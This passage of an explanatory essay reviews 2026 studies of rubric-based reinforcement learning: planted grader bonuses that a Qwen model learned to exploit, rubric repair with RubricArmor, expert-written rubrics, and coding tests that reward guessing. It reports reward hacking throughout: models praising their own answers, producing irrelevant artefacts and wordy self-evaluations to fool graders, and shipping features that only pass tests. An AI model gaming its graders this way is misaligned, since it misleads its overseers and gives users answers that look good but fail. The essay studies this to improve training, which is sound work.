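A fault shared by every rubric does no harm until the model produces an answer that benefits from it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how long this takes by planting known faults in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for medical questions and instruction following, and added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a certain feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a specific format.

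The researchers added the preference to the grader rather than the rubrics, but the effect should be much the same as if every author had added the same misguided criterion to their rubrics. In six of the eight combinations of feature and subject, the training score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The table shows the results for the medical models that learned to exploit a bonus.

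| Medical model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| Trained with no bonus | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

With self-praise, the model ended up worse than before training. With the other two features, it lost most of the benefit of training but still improved slightly, so an author looking only at the final score could conclude that the rubrics were fine.

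The models took between 68 and 478 training steps to exploit a feature. Wang and colleagues found that a model did so sooner if the feature had tended to occur in good answers early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers and below 1 if it is less common. In the instruction-following runs, the model took 116 steps to exploit particular words, which had a ratio of 1.09, and 478 steps to exploit self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53. In two combinations the model never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature in the first place.

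If omissions work similarly, the most dangerous ones concern mistakes that otherwise good answers often make. An ibuprofen rubric loses little by omitting a rule against advising 50 tablets, since a competent model never gives that advice. Omitting a rule against unprompted dosing advice is riskier, because answers that are otherwise clear, complete and helpful can include it. An author with time to read only a few answers might therefore learn more from the best ones than from the worst.

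### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tested whether fixing a rubric's omissions and vague wording before training produces a better model. Their system, RubricArmor, attacks a rubric with bad answers and then repairs it. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the city, so the answer got full marks. In another, the rubric asked for a definition of convergence without saying what the term means, and a wrong definition passed.

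They wrote rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and trained three small models on them. The scores below are win rates against another model's answers, adjusted so that longer answers don't have an advantage.

| Model | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

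Even the unrepaired rubrics improved all three models, which is more evidence that training can tolerate flawed rubrics. On this test, repairing the rubrics helped the weakest model most and made little difference to the strongest, although the strongest gained more from the repairs on another test that also adjusted for style.

Another rubric-writing method scored slightly higher than RubricArmor with Qwen2.5-7B before the adjustment for length, but lower after it. Its rubrics had apparently led the model to write longer answers, much as the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment did.

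The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. In one set, the average rose from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria instead of more of them. Writing out each bad answer also mattered. When the system only described possible weaknesses and patched the rubric for them, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 71.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the full method and 70.1% for no repair. On one set of difficult conversations, these imagined repairs made the rubrics worse overall. Yang and colleagues think the repairs may have penalised valid answers. No people wrote or repaired these rubrics, but a human author who patches a rubric after only imagining a problem could make the same mistake.

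Scoring a good answer can also reveal a bad rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed a section from published computer-science papers and had models write a replacement. Graders using ordinary model-written rubrics scored the models' sections above the human originals every time. The rubrics listed everything in the paper that a section could mention, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised the originals for leaving things out on purpose.

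The researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the human-written sections scored higher. In a small trial with 13 papers, the average score of human sections on held-out papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the models' average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy more than coverage.

Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on rubrics of this kind. In blind comparisons of sections from their own papers, they preferred its writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. They are experts on those papers, but they also built the method, and the comparison doesn't show how a model trained on the original rubrics would have done. Assuming human writing is always better could also mislead, because a rubric might end up rewarding quirks of human style. Even so, an author needs only a few minutes to check whether a draft rubric scores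 a trusted expert's answer above an ordinary model's.

### Training on rubrics that experts wrote

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model on rubrics written by people, which is rarely done. They took 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a set of complicated instructions with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each, and used about 80% of them for training.

The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. Rao and Callison-Burch don't identify a cause. A model that had found a loophole in the rubrics would normally keep raising its score, so unstable training or too much repetition of the same few hundred prompts is a more likely cause. The fall is weak evidence about the quality of the rubrics.

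The model did best halfway through training, when it scored 0.795 on 81 prompts it had not trained on, up from 0.756. The real gain is probably smaller, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten versions. When a different grader marked a fresh set of answers, the improvement was only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

Unlike the models in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, this model gave shorter answers at its best point, averaging 733 tokens instead of 1,097. It improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still didn't meet some about content and facts. Rubrics that rarely reward extra content may not encourage padding, although the two experiments also used different tasks and graders.

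AdvancedIF's developers also trained models on rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the models learned to fool the grader by producing irrelevant artefacts and wordy evaluations of their own work. The developers then added criteria against these tricks. Having experts write the rubrics therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking. Somebody has to keep reading answers after training starts and revise the rubrics when a new trick appears, which a contractor can't do if their project ended when the vendor delivered the batch.

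### What unfair and incomplete tests teach

Coding models have a longer history of training on imperfect checks. In the recorded conversation among Niederman and colleagues at Mechanize, Ege Erdil blamed some of these models' bad habits on tasks that developers had scraped from public software projects. The original programmers wrote the tests to catch future breakages in their own code, not to judge whether a stranger's version was good enough.

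Some of these tests are unfair. The task might be to add a text box to a form, while the test finds the box by an internal label that isn't in the instructions. A model can pass only by guessing the label, so training rewards guessing what the tests check. Rubrics can have the same fault. If an ibuprofen rubric gives three points for naming a particular class of blood-pressure tablet, and the user never said which kind they take, the model learns to guess which class rubric authors usually have in mind.

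Other tests are incomplete. Erdil described pop-up windows that close and lose the user's text if the mouse slips outside the window while the user is selecting that text. A typical test opens the window, enters some text and saves it, so the faulty version passes. Working on anything the tests don't measure uses up output that the model could have used for what they do measure. Erdil thinks this is why models often produce features that look finished but break in ordinary use.

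He also said that instructions don't easily undo such habits. When models run a slow command, they tend to keep only the last few lines of its output, because training gave them a reason to save text but not time. They then have to run the command again when those lines don't contain what they need. When users tell a model to stop doing this, it complies for a few turns and then goes back to the habit. If rubrics instil habits as firmly, a lab can't count on a line in the model's instructions to make up for a penalty missing from training.

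Skill at guessing tests may not carry over well from one kind of software to another. Stephen Yang, the engineer in the conversation, said models write web browsers that do well on a widely used public set of browser tests, but their emulators of an old games console do poorly on similar tests. He presumes the models had trained against the browser tests. By analogy, a fault shared by medical rubrics might mostly harm medical answers, though OpenAI's goblins spread well beyond the personality that first encouraged them.

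These are the opinions of staff at a company that sells carefully made training tasks, and they gave no measurements. But their account fits Mahmoud and colleagues' results, where the model got better at what the rubric listed and worse at what it left out.
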